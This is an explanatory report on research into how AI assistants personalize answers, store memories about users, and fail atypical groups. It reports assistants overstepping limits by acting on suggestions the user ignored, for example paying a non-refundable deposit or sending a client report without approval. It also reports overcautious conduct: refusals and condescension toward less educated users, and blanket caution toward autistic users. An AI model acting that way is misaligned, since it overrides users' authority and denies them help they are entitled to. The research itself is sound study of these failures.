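The evidence suggests that a model often has no single way of treating a group. Kantharuban and colleagues got different results from a label, a hint and a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, from January 2026, used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. The researchers measured how each demographic cue changed the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2. The changes were almost identical for Black and white users indicated by the same type of cue, with a correlation of about 0.98, but less similar for users of the same race indicated by different types of cue, with a correlation of about 0.66.

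The direction of the bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with one cue and less favourable answers with another. Testing only one type of cue would have shown a different direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases.

One reason is that a cue changes more than the user's apparent race, as with the film recommendations. Dialect alters the wording of the request, and earlier conversations make the prompt longer. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice.

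A model can also recognize a speaker's group but make little use of it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, from October 2026, tested eight speech models. On average, they identified women's voices correctly 95.2% of the time and men's 83.2%. But when they had to recommend the men's or women's version of a product, such as a razor, to match the speaker, they chose correctly for men only 51.1% of the time, about chance. They did well when the prompt stated the speaker's gender in writing.

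Written labels also increased stereotyping. In another test, models chose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical continuation of what a speaker had said. Qwen3-Omni identified 88.1% of elderly speakers as elderly from their voices, but chose the stereotype for them only 53.1% of the time. When the prompt also stated that the speaker was elderly, this rose to 85.3%. The voices were synthetic and the answers multiple-choice, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary conversation. But a model that seems fair to older people when given only their voices may stereotype them more once another part of the system has written "elderly" in its notes.

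## Why do wrong assumptions about a user last?

Many assistants now keep notes about their users, so a wrong guess can last beyond the conversation that produced it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces one such guess through a simulated assistant's memory. The assistant suggests that Joanna, an invented user, choose audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. Joanna doesn't respond to the suggestion and asks when her passport expires. LangMem, a program that stores and retrieves notes for AI assistants, then records that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and gives as an example a memoir she supposedly chose in the author's reading. When she later wants another audiobook, all four models tested buy the version read by its author without checking with her. One of them, Qwen, cites her preference as the reason.

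Joanna had never expressed that preference or chosen that memoir. The system saved the assistant's own suggestion as a note about her and retrieved it when she mentioned audiobooks, and the models acted on it. If she now asked for a celebrity's reading, the system would also have to revise the note, and it might fail to do so.

An assistant can record a typical-user default in the same way. If the woman in Hamburg ignored a suggested direct train and asked about hotels in Vienna, the assistant might add "prefers direct trains" to its notes about her, and it would then plan every later trip accordingly.

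### Guesses that start with the model

Joanna's false preference began as a suggestion, but models also make up facts about users. In MirageBench, Sun and colleagues gave models three facts about each invented person, and 35% to 49% of a model's claims were over-inferences. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer from the same facts and label each item as stated or inferred, the judging model found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items. Models seem to stop separating stated facts from guesses when they have to write something, such as a letter of recommendation, that isn't convincing without specific achievements. In those letters, 40.4% of the claims were fabrications.

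A memory system could have the model check its own claims before saving them. This helps somewhat within a single model, because most models flagged more problems in their worse answers, but it is a poor way to decide which model to trust. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of the 12 models, while the judge flagged 48.7%, the highest. Across all 12, the two rates had a correlation of −0.60, though with so few models the margin of error includes zero.

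Of the claims about people who defy expectations, 37.0% were unsupported, compared with 44.8% for people who conform to them and 43.9% for people with no strong associations either way. This seems to suggest that such guesses are less of a risk for unconventional users. About two thirds of the gap between the unconventional and conventional groups came from claims that the judge classed as stereotypes, which made up 7.6% of claims about the unconventional group and 12.7% about the conventional one.

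However, both rates include lucky guesses. These should be more common for conventional people, who are more likely to have the other traits a stereotype predicts.

The group with fewer unsupported claims could easily be the group with more false ones. Suppose, using invented proportions, that half of the unsupported claims about conventional people are false, compared with three quarters of those about unconventional people. Then 22% of all claims about the conventional group are false (half of 44.8%), compared with 28% for the unconventional group (three quarters of 37.0%). The unconventional group has the higher share of false claims whenever its unsupported claims are false more than about 1.2 times as often as the conventional group's.

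### How a suggestion becomes a fact about the user

Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios like Joanna's to find out how often an assistant mistakes its own suggestion for the user's wish. In each, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. The user agrees to it in one version and changes the subject in another. At least two weeks later an invitation arrives, and the assistant should accept it in the first version and ask the user in the second. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose judged a sample of the scenarios and agreed with this standard 88% of the time.

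The researchers combined four small or fast models from 2026 with four memory programs. No combination handled both versions correctly in more than 23% of scenarios. The researchers also ran a version in which the assistant had never proposed the action. With the memory programs, the models carried out the action 9 to 38 percentage points more often after an ignored proposal than after none. Making a suggestion therefore made an assistant more likely to act as if the user had agreed.

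The stored notes help explain why wrong assumptions last. The researchers also tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their built-in memory systems. Of the ignored proposals they kept, the assistants recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

Better recall can make an assistant more presumptuous if its notes don't show where a preference came from. In a further test, Qwen acted on 26% of ignored proposals when it used a memory program called Mem0. This rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the proposals to its notes, and fell to 29% when they also added whether the user had accepted them. In one scenario, three models asked before paying a non-refundable $95 deposit for a campsite, but all three paid it after the researchers added the ignored proposal to the notes.

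Silence is ambiguous. Joanna had not rejected the suggestion, so the models were making an unsupported guess, not overriding her. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and gave no response at all to 24.3%. A person can often tell implicit acceptance from a lack of response by the context, but the agents in the study treated the two much alike. Choosing an audiobook without asking is a minor liberty, but sending a market report to a client without the user's approval is more serious, and all four models did so in another scenario.

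### What ChatGPT had written about 65 people

Real memories look better than these simulations suggest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of the histories contained a total of 2,050 saved memories.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, especially in other languages. Still, the finding fits OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

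The researchers also report that 84% of the entries were grounded in what users had said. They measured this by comparing the words in each entry with the words in the user's messages and earlier memories, which is a generous test. More words match by chance when the comparison text is longer, and the figure was 47% when the comparison covered only the message that triggered the entry. An entry can also count as grounded because it repeats an earlier memory, even if that memory was wrong.

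In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. In one of the weakly supported cases, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else, and the note doesn't record that uncertainty.

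The last two categories make up 9% of entries, or about 185 notes, nearly three for each person with saved memories. Some were probably accurate, because GPT-4o rated them without being able to see files that users had uploaded. For example, it rated an entry giving the user's name as unsupported, but the name may well have been in an uploaded document.

The contrast with the 35% to 49% in MirageBench is smaller than it appears because the two studies measure different things. MirageBench counts claims in answers to requests such as "describe my apartment", many of which encourage the model to make up details, while the audit counts notes that ChatGPT saved. A model can also draw an unsupported conclusion from an accurate note. For example, the note "User is a software engineer" may be true, but the assistant may still assume that the user's apartment is minimalist.

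The audit also doesn't show whether the notes remained true. Just over half of the entries described the user's state of mind, and 14% of those concerned emotions. For example, ChatGPT wrote that one user had been feeling lonely at times. Such a note can be faithful when ChatGPT writes it but misleading a month later.

### Finding the note but not the evidence against it

An assistant with months of conversations usually relies on a memory program to find the few stored items that most resemble the current request, rather than rereading everything. If Joanna requests an audiobook, the program is likely to find the note about her taste in audiobooks and miss her question about her passport, which is the only sign that she had ignored the suggestion.

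Chen and colleagues tested A-Mem, a program that stores conversations as linked notes. In 94% of the matched scenarios, its stored notes contained enough information to tell an accepted proposal from an ignored one, but the five notes it retrieved never did. The researchers think this happens because people tend to answer proposals briefly, without naming the subject, so a search by subject misses the answer. A brief correction such as "no, the other one" would presumably be just as hard to find.

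They also sorted the models' errors by the point at which the necessary information became unavailable:

| What the assistant used | Lost when writing notes | Lost in retrieval | Available but not used | Other or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| Full conversation history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |

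The programs failed at different steps. LangMem mostly lost the information before storing it, as it did with Joanna, while A-Mem stored it and failed to find it again. The last row shows that models given the entire history still made mistakes, usually despite having the evidence they needed. Replacing summaries with complete records would therefore not solve the problem by itself, at least for these models.

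*HorizonBench* shows that retrieval can also miss the reason a note is out of date. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. One user enjoys Socratic discussions of philosophical questions. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct, practical frameworks, but doesn't say so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. A search based on that question may not return the conversation about her new job, because the question doesn't mention the job.

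A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, fewer than the 22.1% expected from picking the same number of turns at random. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, was right about 52.1% of changed preferences when it had the full history, but 40% to 43% when it had only search results or the most recent turns.

### How stored notes change the answers

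Once a note has reached the model, it can influence answers to unrelated questions. *OP-Bench*, by Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), tests this with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 simulated users. One user, whose notes are about cooking and kitchen tools, asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two ways browsers exchange data with websites. Models lose points for bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with false statements, and giving similar answers to different questions.

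With memory, the models scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than they did without it. Part of that drop was inevitable, since a model without memory has no stored details about the user to mention when they're irrelevant. The other measures are better evidence of harm. When GPT-4o mini used Mem0, its score for resisting factual errors in the user's questions fell from 81.0 to 44.4 out of 100, and its score for varied answers fell from 71.9 to 56.0.

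Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory programs returned notes even for unrelated questions, when returning nothing would have been better. The models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input when producing the next word. The high attention to the notes fits the drop in scores but doesn't prove that the notes determined the answers.

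A profile can have the same effect as a note. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a widowed, retired police officer who asks what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 defines it correctly, then adds that he might compare it to crime statistics, "given your background as a retired police officer". The remark does little damage, but it shows how readily a model infers how someone thinks from one fact about them.

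For atypical users, what the assistant leaves out is more important. Wang and colleagues had 13 models answer 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. For each request, they pooled the options from all the answers and determined which would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options when given no information about the person, 66.4% when given notes from earlier conversations, 34.2% when given a profile, and 35.1% when given both. The other models also mentioned a smaller share when given information about the person, and which useful options they omitted varied with the person's gender, age and physical health.

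The size of this effect is uncertain. For one request, the researchers counted all 13 pooled options as useful to every person whose results they print, so any short answer would have scored badly. Still, personalized answers to that request contained three to six options, compared with five to nine without a profile. In a separate statistical analysis in the same paper, the researchers estimated that the average loss from a profile was only about 5.5 percentage points. A shorter list can also be more helpful than a long one, and the researchers stress that such changes aren't always harmful.

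But narrower answers can help a wrong assumption last. If Joanna's assistant shows her only audiobooks read by their authors, she can't choose any others, and her purchases will seem to confirm the note. If the assistant updated its estimate after each purchase, it would be treating its own selection as evidence of what she would choose. The false example in LangMem's note already works this way, since anyone who checked the note would find a purchase that appears to support it.

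None of these experiments followed such a loop long enough to see whether it grows. Sun and colleagues say that earlier inferences spread as errors across turns and subjects, citing several studies, including *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* by Ma and others (2026).

### When the user contradicts the note

If an assistant has saved a wrong assumption about a user in a note, and the user's correction changes only the next answer, the assumption will return the next time the assistant reads the note.

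Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot of this step, in which two invented users each sent eight messages and the model updated its notes after each one. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth, and the model dropped only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, replaced 81.6% of its attributes in each round.

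No model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. After one user's second message, GPT-5.5 inferred that the user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh message, the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", but GPT-5.5 kept the inference.

This is weak evidence of a general failure. With two users and eight messages each, there can't have been many contradictions to act on. The instructions also favoured keeping earlier entries, because they told the models not to remove one unless a new message directly contradicted it. They did allow removal after a contradiction, so they don't fully excuse the result. But the message about the city is not a clear contradiction, since someone who lives in a smaller city, or who has visited big ones for work, could have written it.

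Chen's group tested clearer corrections in scenarios where the user accepts an arrangement and explicitly replaces it in a later session, for example by asking the assistant to check before replying to invitations. With the full conversation history, the models followed the new arrangement 73.6% of the time. With the memory programs, they did so between 39.5% (Mem0) and 59.1% (LangMem) of the time, even though the users had done everything that could reasonably be expected of them.

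### Outdated preferences

*HorizonBench* has a much larger sample, with 4,245 questions, but its users' preferences are harder to infer. Each question has five possible answers. When a user's preference has changed, one of the wrong answers matches the old preference. A model that picked at random among the four wrong answers would choose that one 25% of the time.

When the 25 models in the main comparison answered wrongly, they picked it 29.2% of the time on average, only about four percentage points more often than chance. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects appeared in all 25 models, so they are probably real. But most of the errors had some other cause, and the models also did badly on unchanged preferences.

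Overall accuracy was low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25 tested, all got wrong without the history. The best model was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On one subset of questions, the share of wrong answers that matched the old preference rose from 38.2% to 58.8% when the researchers rewrote the users' messages to express preferences only indirectly.

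Whether a model should have noticed the change is debatable. Becoming a chief executive doesn't necessarily make someone tire of Socratic discussion, and an assistant that assumed so would be stereotyping chief executives. The researchers' own survey of 160 people supports some caution. Participants rated six preferences before a planned new experience and again two weeks later. Two to five of the ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of these experiences. An assistant will therefore usually be right to leave a preference unchanged after a life event.

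The benchmark gives models more evidence than the event itself. In most histories, the user's later conversations reflected the new preference more often than the old one. When three people who knew the old preference read the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new one in 86.7% of the cases checked. So users often gave clues to the new preference without correcting the old one.

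On 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, received only the relevant conversations and answered 27.0% and 58.0% correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. Even the strongest recent models may therefore miss a change that the user only implies. They do better when the user states it explicitly, but their accuracy is still far from perfect.

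### What people notice in AI companions

People who use AI companions (apps that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character) may talk to the same character for months or years, so they are well placed to notice stale assumptions. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight such users about memory.

One user had an AI companion for everyday company, as if they lived together. The companion treated the user as "introverted" in every situation, although the user was sometimes outgoing. The user also reported that explicit corrections could help, which fits the improvement in HorizonBench after a plain statement. But the user had to notice the pattern first, and that may take a long time when repeated suggestions of quiet evenings at home seem considerate.

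Another participant gave a clearer example of an assumption that lasted despite contrary evidence. The participant asked one day for something iced to cool down, and in the next turn the companion repeated its reminder not to have cold drinks. "He does not respect my current choice," the participant said. The old preference may well have been real, and the reminder may once have been welcome, but the companion should have followed the newer request that day. The same participant complained that it still considered them "very guarded" even when they spoke openly.

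Some of the mistakes began with the kind of inference MirageBench measures. One participant often confided in a companion, and it concluded that they wanted a listener more than advice. "I do not need him to be a listener," they objected. Other participants described outdated notes. One companion kept bringing up a cold from weeks earlier, and one person thought a companion should remember a passing mood for a week at most, if at all.

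Guo and colleagues don't claim that these experiences are common, and a sample of eight people, most of them users of role-play apps, can't show that they are. Not all participants wanted their companions to remember less. One was annoyed at having to give the same instructions and materials again, and others said that a well-timed reference to something they had shared made the character feel real. One participant described the problem by saying, "He cannot tell which memories fit which moment."

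## Who is harmed most?

A reminder not to have cold drinks is a small annoyance, but other wrong assumptions do more harm. An assistant may give some users *worse answers*, with more errors or refusals. It may give them *narrower advice* by leaving out options they would have wanted, as GPT-5.4 did when it had a profile of the user. It may *misrepresent* them, as ChatGPT did when it gave Jess Smith a second arm. Or it may leave them to *correct the mistake*, which can mean rewording a prompt repeatedly or sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

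Complaints are better evidence of misrepresentation and wasted effort than of poor advice, which is harder to notice. Someone who gets four suggestions instead of eight doesn't know that four are missing, and a wrong answer about chemistry looks fine to someone who knows no chemistry.

"Harmed most" can also refer to either the total number of failures or the risk to each user. Suppose one request in 100 comes from an atypical user, and an assistant fails on 30% of those requests but 5% of the rest. In 10,000 requests, it fails atypical users 30 times and everyone else 495 times. Typical users experience most of the failures, but an atypical user is six times as likely to experience one on any given request. Most research concerns this individual risk.

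### Advice for people who say they are autistic

The most detailed evidence of narrower advice concerns autism. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies, such as being introverted, creative, mean or bad at comforting others, and wrote a dilemma for each. In the dilemma about introversion, a user is tired after work and can't decide whether to join colleagues for drinks. Each model wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 scenarios per stereotype. The models then had to recommend one of two options in each scenario.

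Each model answered each scenario ten times in each of four conditions: the user gave no personal information, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotypical trait (for example "introverted" or "shy"), or claimed its opposite ("outgoing"). Comparing the last two conditions shows whether the trait is relevant to the dilemma. It usually was, as the advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

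Saying "I am autistic" changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, and 22 of these involved just four stereotypes. The table combines the six models' recommendations for those four. Its last column gives the lowest and highest effect sizes (φ) among the models, where 0 means disclosure makes no difference and 1 means it completely determines the advice. By convention, an effect of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

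| Stereotype | Cautious option | Recommended without disclosure | Recommended with disclosure | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline an invitation | 35% | 74% | 0.28–0.59 |
| Obsessive | Stick with a favourite | 42% | 82% | 0.37–0.55 |
| Aromantic | Stay home instead of dating | 34% | 46% | 0.03–0.20 |
| Dangerous | Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | 0.03–0.13 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice changed most on invitations. It advised declining in 15.5% of cases when users didn't mention autism and in 74.4% when they did.

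In the raw counts, the label also often had more influence than the trait it supposedly signals. When users called themselves introverted, shy or something similar, the models told them to decline 55% of the time, compared with 74% for autistic users. Five of the six models were more cautious with autistic users, while Gemini treated the two groups alike. The models told self-described obsessive users to stick with a favourite 69% of the time, compared with 82% for autistic users.

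Stereotypes account for only part of the change, as Wohn and colleagues also conclude. Llama and DeepSeek recommended confrontation less often to autistic users but more often to users who called themselves dangerous. If the models had avoided recommending confrontation because they associated autism with danger, they should have discouraged both groups. A general habit of caution towards autistic people fits these results better.

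The prompts may have exaggerated the effect. They introduced autism with the words "I have the following attribute", which suggests that autism is relevant to the question, and they required a choice between A and B. In an ordinary conversation, a model could suggest going for one drink and leaving early.

The user in these scenarios is also undecided, so the study tests what models infer from a label but can't show whether they would override a stated wish. To test that, researchers would have to use prompts like "I'm autistic, I'm going to the party, and I need help choosing a present" and count how often the model tried to talk the user out of going.

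### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn, who is autistic, also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Each saw three charts of how disclosure changed the models' recommendations, and three pairs of full-length answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question, one with disclosure and one without.

Participants disagreed about whether the cautious advice was harmful. One "really appreciated" it and didn't want to be pushed into something that would lead to burnout. Another said the advice might help them feel more confident because it would draw on more than their own thoughts. A third was furious at advice against asking someone out and worried about what it could do to the person who received it, but a fourth thought that advice made some sense in the scenario. A participant who objected to being told to hold back and blend in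 said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Sometimes the same person found one cautious answer helpful and another patronizing.

Several participants liked other effects of disclosure. They found the full-length answers more specific, with more concrete steps. Some also found the tone clinical, and one especially cold reply prompted the question about Spock in the paper's title.

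Participants tended to judge a recommendation more favorably after reading the model's reasons for it. One expected the reasoning to be condescending and was surprised that it was about the person's comfort. This is some evidence about how the advice comes across, but a considerate explanation doesn't make the advice suit the person better.

Staying home is good advice for someone close to burnout, so the models' caution mainly harms autistic people who are lonely and would have benefited from going out. Because each suggestion is reasonable on its own, they may never connect the advice with a year of little social contact. Nobody has followed users for long enough to see whether this happens.

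Most participants said they would still tell an assistant that they were autistic if they wanted advice about other people. Some would describe specific traits instead of using the label, and one recommended asking every question twice, once mentioning autism and once not, and comparing the answers. Asking twice and comparing is a lot of work for an everyday question, such as one about drinks, and people who don't mention autism have no reason to do it.

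### Less schooling and less fluent English

As early as 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that language models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They put a short description of the user before each question. One described a Harvard-educated neuroscientist, and another described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, fishes, repairs old cars and writes broken English.

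On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for users who weren't native speakers. Accuracy dropped most for users who belonged to both groups.

A better-controlled comparison changed only the user's schooling and country, keeping the hobbies the same and the wording similar. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no user description, 94.8% when the user was described as an educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little schooling, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 stayed between 95.4% and 96.2% throughout, so not every model had this problem.

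Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested a topic closer to his interests, such as fishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking.

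The mockery suggests that Claude may have given some of its wrong answers because it took the description of the user as a role to play. One reply about investing opened with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and went on to describe what people do "in my village". Answering in character would not help a real Alexei, but it is a different mistake from assuming that he can't understand the right answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

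Newer models appear to react much less to such labels. *Remembered as Brief* (November 2026) tested four models with one line in their memory saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The researchers measured how often an answer left out information the user needed for a decision, and expected the rate to rise by at least 10 percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek. The largest rise was 8 points, for Gemini with a second-language speaker, and most of the others were small enough to be due to chance.

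Other kinds of memory were far more harmful. A stored preference raised Gemini's rate of missing information from 16% to 64%, and a long memory alone raised it to 40%. On this measure, a user who once asked an assistant to change its style may be at greater risk than one who mentions leaving school early.

How people write can still affect how accurately a model answers, though. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 correctly answered 85.7% of the original questions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When the questions were rewritten in second-language English, it got 73.7% right in the French-speaker version and 68.8% in the Arabic-speaker version. Even the highest rate of typos lowered its score by only about five points when the English was otherwise standard. Some of the drop may not reflect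 a failing of the model, because rewriting an exam question can make it harder even for a human expert to understand.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, varying their fluency. The 34 open models they tested gave substantially worse responses to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent. The models didn't copy misspellings, but they echoed the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. Someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is weak may therefore get a weaker letter.

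Matching a user's style is often a reasonable first guess, but it makes little sense when the user wants help with that style. None of this shows that the models judge second-language speakers to be less intelligent. They may understand the request less well, or continue in the register they were given. The result is the same for the user, but better comprehension would fix only the first problem.

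### When an ordinary answer does harm

An answer that suits most people can be dangerous for someone who interprets it differently. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that this puts psychiatric patients at particular risk.

One argument about who is harmed most starts from two kinds of typicality. An output is *model-typical* if it is what the model would usually produce for a given prompt. An interpretation is typical if most people in a population would share it. Models learn from text by the general population, so model-typical outputs tend to suit people whose interpretations are typical. Psychiatric patients are more likely than other people to interpret language atypically, for example during a paranoid episode, so these outputs are more likely to be wrong for them.

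In the paper's main example, a man with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia writes that "the cartel is after me" and asks what to do. The usual answer would suggest calling the police or going into hiding. That might be sensible for someone a cartel was really chasing, but it treats this man's delusion as fact and could strengthen it. He may also be happy with the answer, in which case an assistant that learned from his ratings would learn to give it again.

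In the cartel example, the model misunderstands the patient, who would take "go into hiding" to mean what anyone else would. Another of Garcia and colleagues' examples fits the argument better. Most people would read "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but a person prone to paranoia might read it as a suggestion that they kill themselves.

Recognizing that a belief is false isn't enough to determine how a model should respond. If a patient says that aliens have chosen him for a mission, a psychiatrist might acknowledge how important this feels to him, gently question the belief or change the subject. The right response depends on the patient, how much he trusts the psychiatrist and what else is happening in the treatment.

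The main objection is that developers could train models on more data from such patients. Garcia and colleagues agree that this would help people whose symptoms follow a familiar pattern, whom they call "typically atypical", but argue that it wouldn't cover "atypically atypical" patients. They cite a study that found even major depression can involve 227 combinations of symptoms. They also imagine an anxious patient who is running out of medication during a snowstorm while their partner is stranded at work. A chatbot that knew the diagnosis might suggest calling the partner, which could remind the patient how alone they are. It could ask questions first, but people in a crisis can't always explain what is wrong, and a text chatbot can't see their faces.

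This reply shows that some errors would remain, but not how many. A human on a telephone helpline can't see faces either, and Garcia and colleagues concede that the patient in the snowstorm couldn't have reached a therapist. They didn't test any chatbot in their paper. Researchers could test whether a current assistant would tell the man with schizophrenia to hide, preferably by asking it many times and in the middle of long conversations.

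This patient's case is an exception to the idea that assistants should defer to what users say about themselves. Taking him at his word causes harm, whereas taking the woman in Hamburg at her word prevents it. His case also shows why frequency alone is a poor measure of harm, since an answer that feeds a delusion is worse than a great many unwanted suggestions of direct trains. Garcia and colleagues point out that a rare error can justify strong precautions if its consequences are severe.

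### The user who disagreed with 62% of the decisions

People can also be badly served without belonging to any recognized group. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* by comparing a model's decisions with each user's own. They asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain whether certain apps should have access to things like their location, contacts and microphone. Each person made about 48 usable decisions. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 then made the same decisions, first with no information about the user and then with the user's short description of their attitude to privacy.

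The table shows how often the models agreed with the user they matched worst, the median user, and the user they matched best.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generic | 38% | 67% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, personalized | 22% | 72% | 100% |
| Mistral, generic | 27% | 71% | 91% |
| Mistral, personalized | 17% | 72% | 100% |

The generic GPT-4o agreed with its median user on 67% of decisions to allow or deny access. It agreed with one user on only 38%, which is below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

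Some spread in the scores is inevitable with so few decisions per person. If the model's true rate of agreement were 67% for everybody, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about seven points. A score of 38% would then be more than four standard deviations below the median, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The actual standard deviation was ten points. A generic assistant can't satisfy everyone, though, because people's preferences differ. The researchers classed 15 of the requests as matters of personal preference, and more than three quarters of participants agreed on only four of them.

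Personalization raised GPT-4o's agreement by about four points on average, but the lowest score fell from 38% to 22%, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. The paper doesn't report whether agreement rose or fell for the person who started at 38%, or how gains varied with the initial score, so it is unclear whether the worst-served users benefited as a group.

Groschupp and colleagues found that the ten users with the largest improvements had made strong statements that matched their choices. One user, for example, granted every permission an app requested. Very privacy-conscious users also gained more than most. Among the ten users with the largest losses, some had made a strong statement and then decided the opposite way, while others had given a balanced statement and made mixed decisions.

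Personalization thus worked best for people whose unusual preferences could be stated in one sentence. It is harder to summarize the preferences of someone who allows location access for maps but not for shopping, except when travelling. An assistant can easily turn a user's balanced statement into a rule that the user never follows.

The models' defaults also seem to have influenced some decisions even after the models received users' statements. More than two thirds of participants denied access for 31 combinations of app and permission. Without users' statements, GPT-4o denied access for 28 of these combinations and allowed it for three. With the statements, it denied access 91.4% of the time for the 28, but only 34.8% of the time for the other three, although most users wanted to refuse there too. Three combinations are a small sample, and the researchers didn't study the effect systematically.

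A model's decision can differ from a user's without harming them. When participants saw GPT-4o's reasons for a decision that differed from theirs, they sided with the model 49% of the time. They did so more often when they had allowed access and the model had refused it (60%) than in the reverse case (27%). But as with the autistic participants, the explanation may have persuaded some of them without being right.

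Wrongly allowing access is also more harmful than wrongly refusing it, because it can permanently expose the user's contacts, while a wrong refusal takes only a few taps to fix. With personalization, GPT-4o allowed something the user had refused in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%, and refused something the user had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%. A privacy-conscious user might accept that trade-off even if the model's decisions matched theirs no more often overall.

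### How a minority preference disappears in training

Training an assistant on pooled ratings favours the majority's preferences, so unusual ones can be lost before a user's first conversation. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting which answers people prefer and checked how each worked for individual raters.

One dataset had eight simulated raters, one of whom agreed with the majority verdict only 33% of the time. The standard method, which pools the ratings, failed to capture this rater's preferences. Training a separate model for each rater preserved them. A third method, which trained one shared model that also learned about each rater, had the best average accuracy, up to 6% better than separate models, but it captured the minority rater's preferences only partly.

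A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the shared model and might never notice the harm to the minority rater. But separate models need a lot of data from each person, and in two of the three datasets, training a model on one person's preferences made it noticeably worse at judging safety and reasoning. The method that adapted best to newcomers, using 30 to 300 of their comparisons, did not protect the minority rater.

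This is weak evidence about real people, because the minority consists of one simulated rater and the model, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The same study included five real people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts. Each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and personalization made little difference for them. Pooling harms people only to the extent that they disagree, so testing it on raters who mostly agree will make it look harmless.

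### People whom researchers have hardly studied

Most studies of groups use labels that fit easily into a prompt, such as "autistic", "Black" or "left school at 15". These labels make experiments manageable but leave out many people whom assistants could serve badly.

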